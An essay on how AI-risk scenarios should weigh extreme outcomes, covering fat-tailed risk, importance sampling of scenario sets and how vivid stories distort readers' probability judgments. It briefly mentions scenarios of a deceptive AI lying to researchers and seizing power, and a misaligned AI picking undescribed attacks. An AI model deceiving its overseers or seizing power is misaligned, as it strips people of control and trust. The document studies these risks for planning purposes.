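The two distributions are similar over the range where scientists have most of their evidence, but at 10°C they differ by a factor of 20,000. With the fat tail, 12°C of warming is about one-eighth as likely as 6°C, so it adds more to the expected loss if it does more than eight times as much damage. With the thin tail, it would have to do tens of millions of times as much.

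Weitzman argues that the less forecasters know, the more probability they should generally give to extreme outcomes. Suppose a forecaster knows a quantity follows a bell curve but does not know whether its spread (standard deviation) is 1 or 2. The chance of a result more than 6 units above the mean is about 1 in a billion if the spread is 1 and 1 in 740 if it is 2. A forecaster who considers both equally likely should put the chance at about 1 in 1,500. Using the average spread of 1.5 would give a far too low estimate of 1 in 32,000. Almost all of the chance of an extreme result comes from the wider curve, which past data rarely rule out because extreme events are rare.

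Takeoff forecasts have a similar problem, because they depend on rates of improvement that nobody has measured well. A forecaster who averages over the plausible values will give more weight to very fast and very slow takeoffs than one who uses a single best estimate.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, popularized a related distinction in *The Black Swan* (2007). If the heaviest person alive joins a crowd of a thousand, the crowd's total weight hardly changes, but if the richest person joins, that person owns nearly all of the crowd's wealth. Taleb argues that wars, market crashes and new technologies behave like wealth, in that a single event can outweigh all the others combined. A long run of ordinary years is therefore poor evidence of how bad the worst year could be. Likewise, an AI industry's record of only moderate harm so far may be a poor guide to the harm it could do.

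Heavy tails also affect how a planner should respond when experts disagree. Weitzman imagines a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model. The chance of at least 10°C is then about 0.7 percent, half the fat-tailed model's figure. If a planner trusts two AI forecasters equally, and one puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent and the other at 0.1 percent, the planner should put it at about 10 percent. However low the sceptic's forecast, the average can't fall below half the higher one. This reasoning is sound if both forecasters deserve equal trust, but it gives alarming forecasts great influence over anyone who trusts experts too readily.

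### How far heavy tails can take the argument

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, took this reasoning to its extreme in what he called the dismal theorem. If the tail of possible losses is fat enough and people dislike ruin strongly enough, the expected loss has no upper limit, and society should be willing to give up everything it produces to avoid the risk. He wanted to show that the results of a cost-benefit analysis can depend almost entirely on where the economist cuts off the tail, and did not take the theorem as literal advice.

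The economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objected that the theorem needs special assumptions, including that losing all consumption would be infinitely bad. A society that believed this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it would hit the Earth, and no real society behaves like that. He also noted that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst asteroid impacts, the share averted in the planning formula is zero, so those impacts should not affect what governments do, however much they add to the expected loss.

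Nordhaus illustrates a practical test with building rules near an earthquake fault. Suppose planners preparing for the worst earthquake in a century would keep buildings 100 metres from the fault. They can then consider the worst earthquake in a thousand years, in ten thousand, and so on, and stop once the best distance levels off. But if it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the least likely earthquakes dominate the decision and there is no natural place to stop.

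Later evidence from climate economics is mixed. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) simulated the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting a little more carbon dioxide, in three widely used models. The distribution of results had a thin tail in two models, but in the third the tail was so fat at low discount rates, which give more weight to the distant future, that the average cost did not exist mathematically. Anthoff and Tol also could not reject the theorem when they pooled 2,786 published estimates from 148 papers. PAGE, one of the two thin-tailed models, uses input ranges with fixed upper limits, so its result partly reflects the limits the modellers chose, as Weitzman had warned.

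The case for planning around extreme AI futures does not depend on infinite losses. Human extinction is a finite harm if only people alive today count, and the catastrophe in the table has the largest expected loss even though its harm is only 200. Scenario writers can apply the earthquake test by considering increasingly extreme futures when planning for AI security, for example, and checking whether the best plan changes. Once it stops changing, even more extreme futures may make good stories but do not improve the plan.

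### Invented probabilities

All of these arguments use probabilities that nobody can measure. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, describes a forecast by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 90 percent chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and later called the forecast "complete gibberish".

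Price replies that safety decisions have always relied on imprecise and disputed estimates. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA had no large trials to settle the matter, and the managers still had to decide whether to launch. Similarly, Weitzman admitted that his own figures for extreme climate warming were wildly uncertain, but he refused to treat a small and imprecise probability as zero.

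These replies show that planners should not ignore a risk because its probability is uncertain, but not that the formula can rank futures reliably. If the probability, harm and share averted for catastrophe could each be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the value of planning for it could be anywhere from about 0.004 to 2.7, or from far below the value of planning for gradual change to far above it.

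The break-even figure is more useful in such cases. A planner who can't say what share of the harm a proposal would avert may still judge whether that share would exceed 1.6 percent. Specialists can discuss that question by looking at the proposal itself. The threshold also depends on guesses. If the probability of catastrophe were 1 percent instead of 5, the proposal would have to avert 8 percent of the harm to break even.

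### Tiny chances of vast harm

Multiplying probability by harm puts no limit on how much weight an unlikely future can get. If the table had a fourth future with a one in a billion chance and a harm of 10 trillion, its expected loss would be 10,000, almost a thousand times the total for the other three. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However much Pascal doubts the promise, the stranger can always offer a larger reward.

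Price accepts the objection in principle but denies that it applies to AI, because the probabilities that experts give for disaster are nowhere near tiny. He has a good case about loss of control, since many of the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But his answer covers only futures to which well-informed people give substantial probabilities. The objection still applies fully to a scenario writer who defends a one-in-a-billion story by pointing to the trillions of people who might otherwise live in the future.

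Even Weitzman used rough probabilities to help decide which extreme catastrophes deserved attention. His 2009 list of possible rivals to climate change included asteroids, pandemics and "runaway computer systems". He estimated that a climate cataclysm within two centuries was about 10,000 times as likely as a large asteroid impact. He also doubted that any of the others was nearly as serious as climate change, though he conceded that this might be little more than intuition.

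### Extremely good outcomes

The formula counts only harm, but AI might also bring enormous benefits. If there is a 5 percent chance of a future 200 units better than today, and planning could secure 5 percent more of that benefit, then planning for it is worth 0.50, the same as the optimistic case for planning against catastrophe. The mathematics of tails doesn't justify looking at only one end. Weitzman says he concentrated on what might go wrong because he was stress-testing standard climate economics. Taleb advises people to expose themselves to surprises that could bring large gains, as well as to protect themselves against ruin.

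Planning for good outcomes could matter a great deal even if people keep control of AI. The figures in the Forethought comparison imply that, if humanity avoids a takeover, its chance of coming close to the best possible future is at most 14 to 27 percent by one researcher's estimates and at most 4 to 7 percent by the other's. If these figures are even roughly right, much of what is at stake lies in futures that avoid the disaster in *AI 2027*'s race ending.

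One good reason to give harm priority is that people who miss a benefit can often get it later, while people who lose control of AI may never get another chance. This argument from reversibility also supports early planning for fast takeoffs, and it has the same limits there. Missing a benefit can also be permanent, as it is for a patient who dies ten years before AI finds a cure. And if a small group gains lasting control of the world, the chance of a much better future could disappear without any visible catastrophe.

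### Replacing probabilities with possibilities

Montgomery and Nelson examined how security officials use fictional scenarios to think about AI. Many officials had moved from "probabilistic" thinking to what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls "possibilistic" thinking, which considers how bad an event would be, regardless of how likely it is. They had some reason to do so. Before September 11, 2001, American agencies received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but they thought the plot so unlikely that they treated it as impossible and took no action.

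The opposite mistake is to round a small probability up to one. Montgomery and Nelson point to the "one percent doctrine", under which officials should treat a threat as certain if it has a 1 percent chance of being real. They link it to the American government's fixation on weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The doctrine multiplies the apparent value of planning for a 1 percent threat by a hundred. Officials who apply it to every threat they can imagine also have no basis for choosing between a likely disaster and an unlikely one of the same size.

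Among those who want more attention for extremes, the criticism applies more to Taleb than to Price and Weitzman, who keep probability in the calculation, however roughly they estimate it. Taleb recommends basing decisions on the consequences of rare events rather than their probabilities, because people can often foresee the consequences but cannot know the probabilities. That advice works well when protection is cheap, as with a smoke alarm, but planners also have to consider how likely the event is when protection is expensive or has dangers of its own.

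In Montgomery and Nelson's example, planners who feared a surprise nuclear attack put weapons on hair-trigger alert, which increased the chance that someone would launch them by accident. Because preparation can increase the risk in this way, the share averted in the formula can be negative. A government that prepared for a hostile superintelligence by racing to build its own could make the same mistake.

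Montgomery and Nelson advise writers to keep scenarios realistic by changing as little as possible about the world and avoiding "heroic assumptions" about technology. They reject the story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips, partly because it distracts from more likely dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. By that standard, the race ending of *AI 2027* deals with the right danger. But they also count as heroic the assumption that humanity will soon reach the "singularity", a point at which AI progress becomes explosively fast. That was reasonable in 2020, but in their November 2026 update, Lifland and his colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. A rule against assuming major breakthroughs is a forecast that they will not happen soon, and writers have to update it like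 any other forecast.

An exercise can be useful even if nobody knows how likely its scenario is, as long as its lessons apply widely. Montgomery and Nelson praise Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise in which American officials responded to an imaginary smallpox attack. It revealed that hospitals had too little spare capacity and that state and federal authorities would clash over decisions. Officials could act on these findings without knowing the chance of a smallpox attack, because a natural epidemic would expose the same weaknesses. An exercise about an AI takeover could be useful in the same way if it revealed, for example, that no official knew who had the authority to shut down a data centre, since that question could be just as urgent in a large cyberattack.

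## How heavily should a set of scenarios lean toward the extremes?

A research group that can write only sixteen AI scenarios has to decide how many should end in catastrophe. It could match the probabilities in the earlier example, which were 80 percent for gradual change, 15 percent for disruption and 5 percent for catastrophe. It would then write about thirteen scenarios of gradual change, two of disruption and one of catastrophe. If it instead followed a method that statisticians have used for more than seventy years, it would write thirteen scenarios of catastrophe, two of disruption and only one of gradual change.

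### Drawing more of what matters

Suppose the group draws its sixteen scenarios at random according to their probabilities, and a reader averages the harm in them to estimate the expected loss, whose true value is 12.3. There is a 44 percent chance that none of the sixteen is a catastrophe, which makes the average about 2.4, and a 19 percent chance that two or more are, which makes it more than 25. The reader would need about 1,200 scenarios to bring the typical error down to 10 percent, because most of the expected loss comes from catastrophes, which are rarely drawn.

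Importance sampling avoids this problem. According to *Variance Reduction Methods*, an online statistics text, Herman Kahn developed it at RAND between 1949 and 1951 to work out how much radiation would get through nuclear shielding. Very few particles pass through a good shield, so a simulation that followed particles at random would need billions of them. Kahn later became famous for his scenarios of nuclear war.

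The method is to draw cases in proportion to their probability times their harm, instead of their probability alone, and then multiply each result by a weight. The weight is the case's true probability divided by the rate at which it was drawn.

| Future | Probability | Harm | Share of scenarios | Weight | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 80% | 1 | 6.5% | 12.3 | 12.3 |
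| Disruption | 15% | 10 | 12.2% | 1.23 | 12.3 |
| Catastrophe | 5% | 200 | 81.3% | 0.0615 | 12.3 |

Each weighted scenario now gives the right answer, so one would be enough. Without the weights, the average harm is about 164, thirteen times the correct figure. A reader who judges likelihood by counting stories will put the chance of catastrophe at 81 percent instead of 5 percent.

With only three futures, anyone can calculate the expected loss directly. Sampling is useful when there are too many to list, as with the 15 million combinations in the study by Kilian and colleagues.

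### What reweighting can repair

The 81 percent share in the table is 10 divided by 12.3, so calculating it requires already knowing the expected loss. For this reason, the Stanford statistician Art Owen, in his lecture *Monte Carlo* (2018), calls the ideal rule perfect but unattainable. In practice, people have to guess which cases matter most, and a bad guess can ruin the estimate.

Owen estimates the probability that random delays would stretch a ten-task software project that should take 15 days beyond 70 days. He first made all ten tasks four times as long on average and ran 10,000 simulations. After reweighting, one simulation had 43 percent of the total weight, and all 10,000 were worth only about five equally weighted simulations. Lengthening only the four tasks that determined the finish date worked well with more simulations, cutting the variance by a factor of about 1,200. Similarly,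 if most AI disasters would need only a few specific failures, a story in which everything goes wrong at once is a poor guide to them.

Scenario writers also can't list every future, so at best they know relative probabilities, such as that gradual change is sixteen times as likely as catastrophe. They then have to divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights in their own sample. Llorente and Martino (2025) note in *Optimality in importance sampling* that this version of the estimate is often the only one available. Its ideal sampling rule is also different. Each case should be drawn in proportion to its probability times the distance between its harm and the average harm. For the three futures, this gives 48 percent gradual change, 2 percent disruption and 50 percent catastrophe. Disruption gets so small a share because its harm of 10 is close to the average of 12.3, so including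 it hardly changes the estimate.

This version always gives an estimate within the range of the sample. If all sixteen scenarios are catastrophes with a harm of 200, the estimate is 200 whatever the weights. With only one scenario, the estimate is that scenario's harm. Someone who has read only the race ending of *AI 2027* therefore cannot correct for how extreme it is without adding milder futures from another source.

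Even a set with only one mild scenario depends heavily on that scenario. In the set of one, two and thirteen, the gradual-change scenario has to count 200 times as much as each catastrophe, which gives it 79 percent of the total weight. The estimate of expected loss is still good, at about 12.6. But Llorente and Martino stress that a sampling rule is ideal for only one quantity. A reader who uses the same set to estimate how many office workers will lose their jobs is relying mainly on the gradual-change scenario.

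Statisticians measure this problem by dividing the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. By that formula, the sixteen scenarios are equivalent to about 1.6 equally weighted ones. A group that leans this far toward catastrophe should be especially careful to make its one calm scenario realistic.

Owen describes a safer compromise, called a defensive mixture, in which a fixed fraction of the cases follow the ordinary odds and the rest follow their estimated importance. If the group splits its scenarios equally between the two rules, it will write about seven on gradual change, two on disruption and seven on catastrophe, and no scenario will need a weight above 2. This mix is better than one with thirteen catastrophes for a set that many people will use for different purposes, and it remains useful if the group has misjudged the harms.

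### Minds that oversample disaster

People may already do something like importance sampling without knowing it. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) argue in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* that the mind evaluates an action by imagining a few possible outcomes. Because there is time to imagine only a few, they argue, people make better decisions if they imagine extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants.

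Their main example is Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver. They value survival at 1, for the thrill, and death at minus one billion. Someone who imagined outcomes according to the odds would have to imagine 51 to refuse the game at least 99.99 percent of the time. If the size of the consequences also influenced which outcomes came to mind, one would be enough, because it would almost always be death.

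Leaning toward the extremes biases judgment. A Russian roulette player who has imagined only death will value the game at minus one billion, about six times worse than its true expected value. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because unbiased estimates based on a few imagined outcomes vary so much that they lead to worse decisions. Their argument is convincing for Russian roulette, which nobody should play at either value. When the decision is closer, a sixfold error can reverse it. If a risk has an expected loss of 10 and removing it would cost 30, a planner who estimates the loss at 60 will wrongly pay to remove it.

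To test the theory, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and how extreme each event was. They excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. The others tended to overestimate the frequency of extreme events more than that of moderate ones. They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and suicide by a factor of 9, while their estimates for headaches were about right. But the most extreme events were also among the rarest, and people may overestimate rare events for other reasons. An earlier experiment by Madan and colleagues avoided this problem by making extreme and moderate outcomes equally frequent, and participants still overestimated how often the extreme ones occurred.

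If the theory is right, a scenario writer's sense of what is likely may already be biased toward disaster. If the writer deliberately adds more catastrophes and uses the same intuition to set their weights, the weights will correct for only part of the bias.

Nobandegani, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues (2018) argue in *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* that how much a person should overrepresent extreme outcomes depends on how many outcomes they have time to imagine. Their formula matches the rule based on distance from the average when that number is large. When it is small, bias matters more, and ordinary outcomes should come up somewhat more often.

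How many more ordinary cases a small set should include depends on the units of harm. With two scenarios, and the harm of gradual change set at 1, the formula leaves the shares close to 48, 2 and 50 percent. If the harm of catastrophe is set at 1 instead, and the other harms are scaled down to match, the shares become about 69, 6 and 26 percent. A theory of the mind can assume a fixed scale of felt value, but planners have no natural unit of harm. They can therefore use Nobandegani and colleagues' general advice to include more ordinary cases in a small set, but can't derive an exact number from it.

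### Scenarios are not random draws

Reweighting requires a known sampling rate, and published scenarios don't have one. Writers choose their stories because they find them plausible, important or neglected, and readers never see the ones they rejected. Nobody knows how often the process that led to *AI 2027* would have produced a story about gradual change. Readers can still assign probabilities to broad classes of future and weight the stories by them, but those probabilities have to come from outside the set of scenarios.

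Climate scientists face a similar problem with extreme weather. Finkel and O'Gorman (2024), in *Bringing statistics to storylines*, compare two ways to simulate it. In ensemble boosting, researchers take several extreme events from a long simulation, slightly alter the conditions one to three weeks earlier, and run the events again. This produces "storylines", which are detailed and physically plausible accounts of weather worse than any on record, but it doesn't show how likely they are. Rare-event algorithms repeatedly copy the simulations that are heading toward an extreme and drop the others, but they give each copy a smaller weight, so researchers can still calculate probabilities. Most AI scenarios resemble storylines in that they describe a future in detail without showing how likely it is.

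Copies of a simulation are useful only if they differ from one another. A standard algorithm copies a simulation and alters the copies when it becomes extreme. This is too late for a sudden rainstorm, which passes before the copies have time to diverge, so they all show the same storm. Finkel and O'Gorman made the changes earlier. Some of the altered simulations then did not produce an extreme event, but those that did were more varied. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, the method was about ten times as efficient as ordinary simulation.

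The two endings of *AI 2027* share a history until researchers find signs that the AI has been lying. They are useful for studying the decision about how to respond, but they reveal little about worlds in which the company never automated its research or China never stole its system. A group can cover more possibilities with the same number of stories by making them diverge earlier.

A set of scenarios should also spread its catastrophes over different causes. Thirteen stories in which two countries race and a deceptive AI takes over provide little more information than two or three would. The set could instead include AI takeovers, seizures of power by a few people, and the slow loss of influence that Forethought calls gradual disempowerment. Engineers do something similar. Owen mentions a study of the electrical grid that dealt with about 5,000 ways it could fail, and notes that one can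 oversample each kind of failure, but only if somebody already knows about it.

### Estimating a loss or choosing a policy

So far the aim has been to estimate how bad things could get. A government usually wants to know what to do, which calls for a different set of scenarios. Lieder and colleagues show that someone choosing between two actions should sample each future in proportion to its probability times the difference the choice makes in it. A person deciding between two lottery tickets gains nothing by imagining that both win $1,000. Likewise, a scenario in which the same catastrophe happens under either policy can't help a government choose between them.

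In the earlier example, planning averted 20 percent of the harm from gradual change, 10 percent from disruption and 1 percent from catastrophe. A government deciding whether such planning is worth its cost should give 39 percent of its scenarios to gradual change, 37 percent to disruption and 24 percent to catastrophe. If planning could avert 5 percent of the harm from catastrophe instead of 1 percent, the shares would be 20, 19 and 62 percent.

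A set of scenarios designed to estimate losses can lead a government to choose the wrong policy. Suppose a government is considering a rule that would slow the use of AI. The rule does 1 unit of harm under gradual change, because people wait longer for useful products, but it prevents 2 units of harm under disruption and 5 under catastrophe.

| Future | Probability | Effect of the rule | Share by probability × harm | Share by probability × effect |
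|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 80% | −1 | 7% | 59% |
| Disruption | 15% | +2 | 12% | 22% |
| Catastrophe | 5% | +5 | 81% | 19% |

On average the rule does slightly more harm than good, by 0.25 units. Yet it helps in 93 percent of the scenarios in the first set, so officials who checked how it performed in each one would almost certainly adopt it. In the second set it helps in only 41 percent, so officials who went with the majority would correctly reject it. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people could make good decisions this way, by imagining a few well-chosen situations and counting how often each action comes out ahead. The count needs no weights because the situations are already chosen according to how likely they are and how much is at stake.

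A government writes scenarios because it doesn't already know what effect a rule would have in every future. It could start with a few scenarios of each kind, see in which kinds its options lead to different results, and write more of those. Owen describes statistical methods that use a pilot round in the same way. These methods can go wrong if the pilot round finds only one kind of trouble. In one of his examples, either of two quantities could exceed a threshold. The algorithm focused on one of them and estimated the total probability at about half its true value.

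### Separating the writers from the underwriters

Someone has to set the weights, and the people who write a catastrophe scenario may be the wrong people to estimate its probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose giving the two jobs to different groups. An agency, public or private, writes a detailed account of an AI catastrophe. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, estimates how often such an event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency combines these estimates with evidence from real incidents, publishes the story with the revised figures, and starts another.

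If underwriters give a scenario a 1 percent chance per year and expect it to cost $50 billion, it adds $500 million to their expected annual loss. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who relies on past events and only occasionally thinks of new ones. If that analyst has a one in five chance of noticing this risk, they will underestimate it by $400 million a year on average.

They model the procedure on an exercise that the American government already runs for terrorism insurance. One year, the government asked insurers to imagine a car bomb containing radioactive caesium at a particular street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. It specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers then estimated their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

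This precedent covers only half of the proposal, because insurers in the exercise were asked mainly about losses, not about how often such attacks would occur. For AI, frequency is probably harder to estimate than losses. The detail that helps an underwriter estimate damage also makes the exact story almost impossible, so underwriters would have to decide which details matter and estimate the frequency of the whole class of similar attacks. They would also have to avoid counting the same class twice. If they gave each of thirteen versions of one AI takeover the 1 percent chance that belongs to the whole class, adding them up would turn a 1 percent risk into 13 percent.

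Carpenter and colleagues expect separating writers from underwriters to help most when writers are too anxious. An underwriter with no stake in the story can give a terrifying scenario a probability close to zero. If the underwriters are just as anxious, the safeguard fails, and an analyst who never read the scenario may be more accurate. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which group is right. Underwriters have a mathematical advantage over the analyst only if their errors cancel out on average, and this assumption is least safe for events that have never happened.

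Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge other problems. They recommend diverse teams because writers may keep choosing dramatic events or ones that resemble earlier stories. They also suggest keeping some scenarios private, because criminals could learn from published ones and a misaligned AI might choose a form of attack that nobody had described. Privacy, however, makes it harder for anyone else to check the estimates. Finally, they warn regulators against imposing the strictest possible rules just because the world ended in one exercise.

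*Dark Speculation* sets out the theory and a procedure but does not report a trial on AI. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether the idea is useless is to try it. The Forecasting Research Institute has already done something close to the half of the procedure that estimates frequency, by asking a panel of experts about a "rapid progress" scenario it had written. It later had to revise its report because of how it had worded the question, so even a separate group of estimators needs carefully worded questions.

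## Do extreme scenarios distort what readers think is likely?

Most people who read an AI scenario have to judge its probability themselves, often just after finishing a gripping account of the end of the world. Marcus argued that people are poor at estimating probabilities from concrete stories. Psychologists have been testing that idea since the 1970s, and their experiments give good reason to worry. But experiments with texts about AI have mostly found small or mixed effects, and nobody appears to have published one that randomly assigned people to read *AI 2027* or a scenario of similar length.

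### Imagining an event

In one of the two experiments in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Students who imagined a Carter victory then thought Carter was more likely to win than students who imagined a Ford victory did, although neither group had learned anything new about the candidates.

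In the second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but their predictions of its season record were no different. Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, which made no further difference. He concluded that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic.

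Imagining an event can also change what people do. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) recounts experiments that Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter published in 1982. People who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe when a company offered it.

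The effect can reverse when an event is hard to picture. Sherman and colleagues found that trying to imagine catching a disease could lower people's estimate of the risk if the symptoms were hard to imagine. If the same is true of AI, scenarios will make readers worry more about the dangers that are easier to picture. Most people can picture a biological attack, but it is harder to picture a society slowly losing influence over its own institutions. A reader who tries and fails may come away less worried about it.

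What people already know also affects what they believe. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) found that people believed more firmly in an imagined event in their own future if it fitted what they knew about their lives, and also if they could picture it easily and vividly. Newcomers to AI have less knowledge to check a story against, so they may be easier to sway than specialists. However, beliefs about one's own life may not work like beliefs about the world.

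### Why extra detail can persuade

Adding detail to a story can make it sound more likely, even though it makes the story less likely. In July 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the two events together.

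In the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this result to futurists who add many details to their predictions. He notes that each group saw only one of the two statements, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

The forecasters who read about Poland may instead have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't considered. Their higher estimate would then be reasonable, and the other group's would be too low. A defender of *AI 2027* could make the same argument about readers who had never thought about what would happen if a company automated its own research.

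Tversky and Kahneman ran other tests that this explanation doesn't fit. They asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the second question, which can't be right, because every man in the second group is also in the first.

People still made the error when money was at stake. In another test, they could win $25 if the sequence of colours they bet on came up when someone rolled a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can't come up unless the shorter one does too. Of the 125 people who played for real money, 65 percent bet on the longer sequence, which looked more typical of a mostly green die.

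The error rate in the heart attack problem fell from 65 to 25 percent when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11 percent when they also asked how many of the men were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that many biases disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities, though in this case some of the error remained. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*.

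Scenario writers could borrow the technique by asking readers to picture 100 futures in which a company automates its AI research. Readers would then say in how many of them a foreign state steals the system, and in how many of those the government responds by speeding up. A reader who answers in that order will find it hard to give the government's response a higher number than the theft.

### Dividing a disaster into parts

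People also give an event a higher probability when someone lists the ways it could happen. They think a person is more likely to have died of "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", though the two phrases mean the same thing. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, and that a fuller description brings more supporting evidence to mind. In their theory,

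*judged probability = support for the event ÷ (support for the event + support for the alternative)*

Suppose a reader has 10 units of support in mind for "AI catastrophe" and 90 for "no AI catastrophe", and so puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent. If the text instead lists an AI takeover (7 units), a seizure of power by a few people (5) and an engineered pandemic (4), the total support for catastrophe is 16 and the reader's estimate rises to about 15 percent, although the actual risk is the same. Listing several ways to avoid catastrophe has the opposite effect. If that raises the support for "no AI catastrophe" from 90 to 130, the estimate falls back to 11 percent.

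Tversky and Koehler tested whether estimates run high because people might assume that a researcher who mentions a category, such as cancer, has a reason to. They let chance choose the category by having each person take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100, although nobody could have read a hint into the choice.

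In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political psychologist Philip Tetlock reported a similar problem with scenario planning. After experts worked through scenarios of several possible futures, the probabilities they gave added up to more than one, even though only one of the futures could happen. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this because they could see how each story might come true and so rated each one as more likely.

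A planner can rescale such estimates so that they add up to 100 percent. If an expert gives three rival futures 50, 45 and 35 percent, the total is 130, and dividing each figure by 1.3 gives about 38, 35 and 27 percent. The rescaled estimates may still be wrong. If the expert spent most of the exercise on the third future, its original 35 percent was probably the most inflated of the three, and dividing all three by the same number doesn't change that.

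A set of scenarios in which catastrophes have different causes should therefore make catastrophe as a whole seem more likely, because it lists the ways AI could go wrong. If Tversky and Koehler are right, one calm scenario labelled "everything else" won't be enough to offset this effect, but writers can counter it by describing several different ways things could go well or change little, in as much detail as the disasters.

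### What happens when people read about AI danger

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing the effect of an extreme scenario. Field surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about two-thirds of them academics, and randomly assigned each to one of four readings. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, an essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario of the near future. The others were a summary of the case for concern by computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by programmer Bill Joy, and a magazine article about preventing malicious uses of AI that did not mention extinction.

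Before and after the reading, participants rated how much they agreed with nine statements, such as that people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. Eighty-seven participants continued past the reading. Their concern increased slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount, and the vivid scenario had about the same effect as the magazine article. One respondent objected to "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

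The result is weaker evidence than it may seem. Each of the four readings went to only about 22 of the 87 people. If the changes in their answers varied about as much as the answers themselves, the average changes for two readings would have had to differ by about one point on the five-point scale for the study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few short texts move experts that far. Participants also rated statements rather than giving probabilities, so someone whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 5 to 15 percent might have given the same rating both times.

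Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, found larger changes among people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

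Before and after the event, 89 people chose one of seven ranges to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming nobody did much to hold companies back. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, and the average, using the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people (54 of the 89) chose the same range both times, and those who knew least about the subject changed their answers the most.

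| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 60 percent of newcomers amounts to nine people, and the 20 percent of experts to two. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many would have changed their answers after hearing a different speaker or just being asked again. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and already put the risk at about 50 percent. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about unhindered companies, the median answer was 5 percent. Another 40 people filled in the first survey but not the second, and they may have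 found the event less convincing.

Soares also had a stake in the result, since he argued the case, co-wrote the book and co-wrote the study of how well the argument worked. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to agree with a speaker but doesn't remove it. And the audience heard a talk and a debate, which may persuade people differently from a story they read alone.

Alarming texts can also change people's attitudes toward AI more than their expectations. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterward, the readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was much stronger for the change in opinion about AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if that opinion had changed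 as if it hadn't, compared with 37 times for confidence in safety testing.

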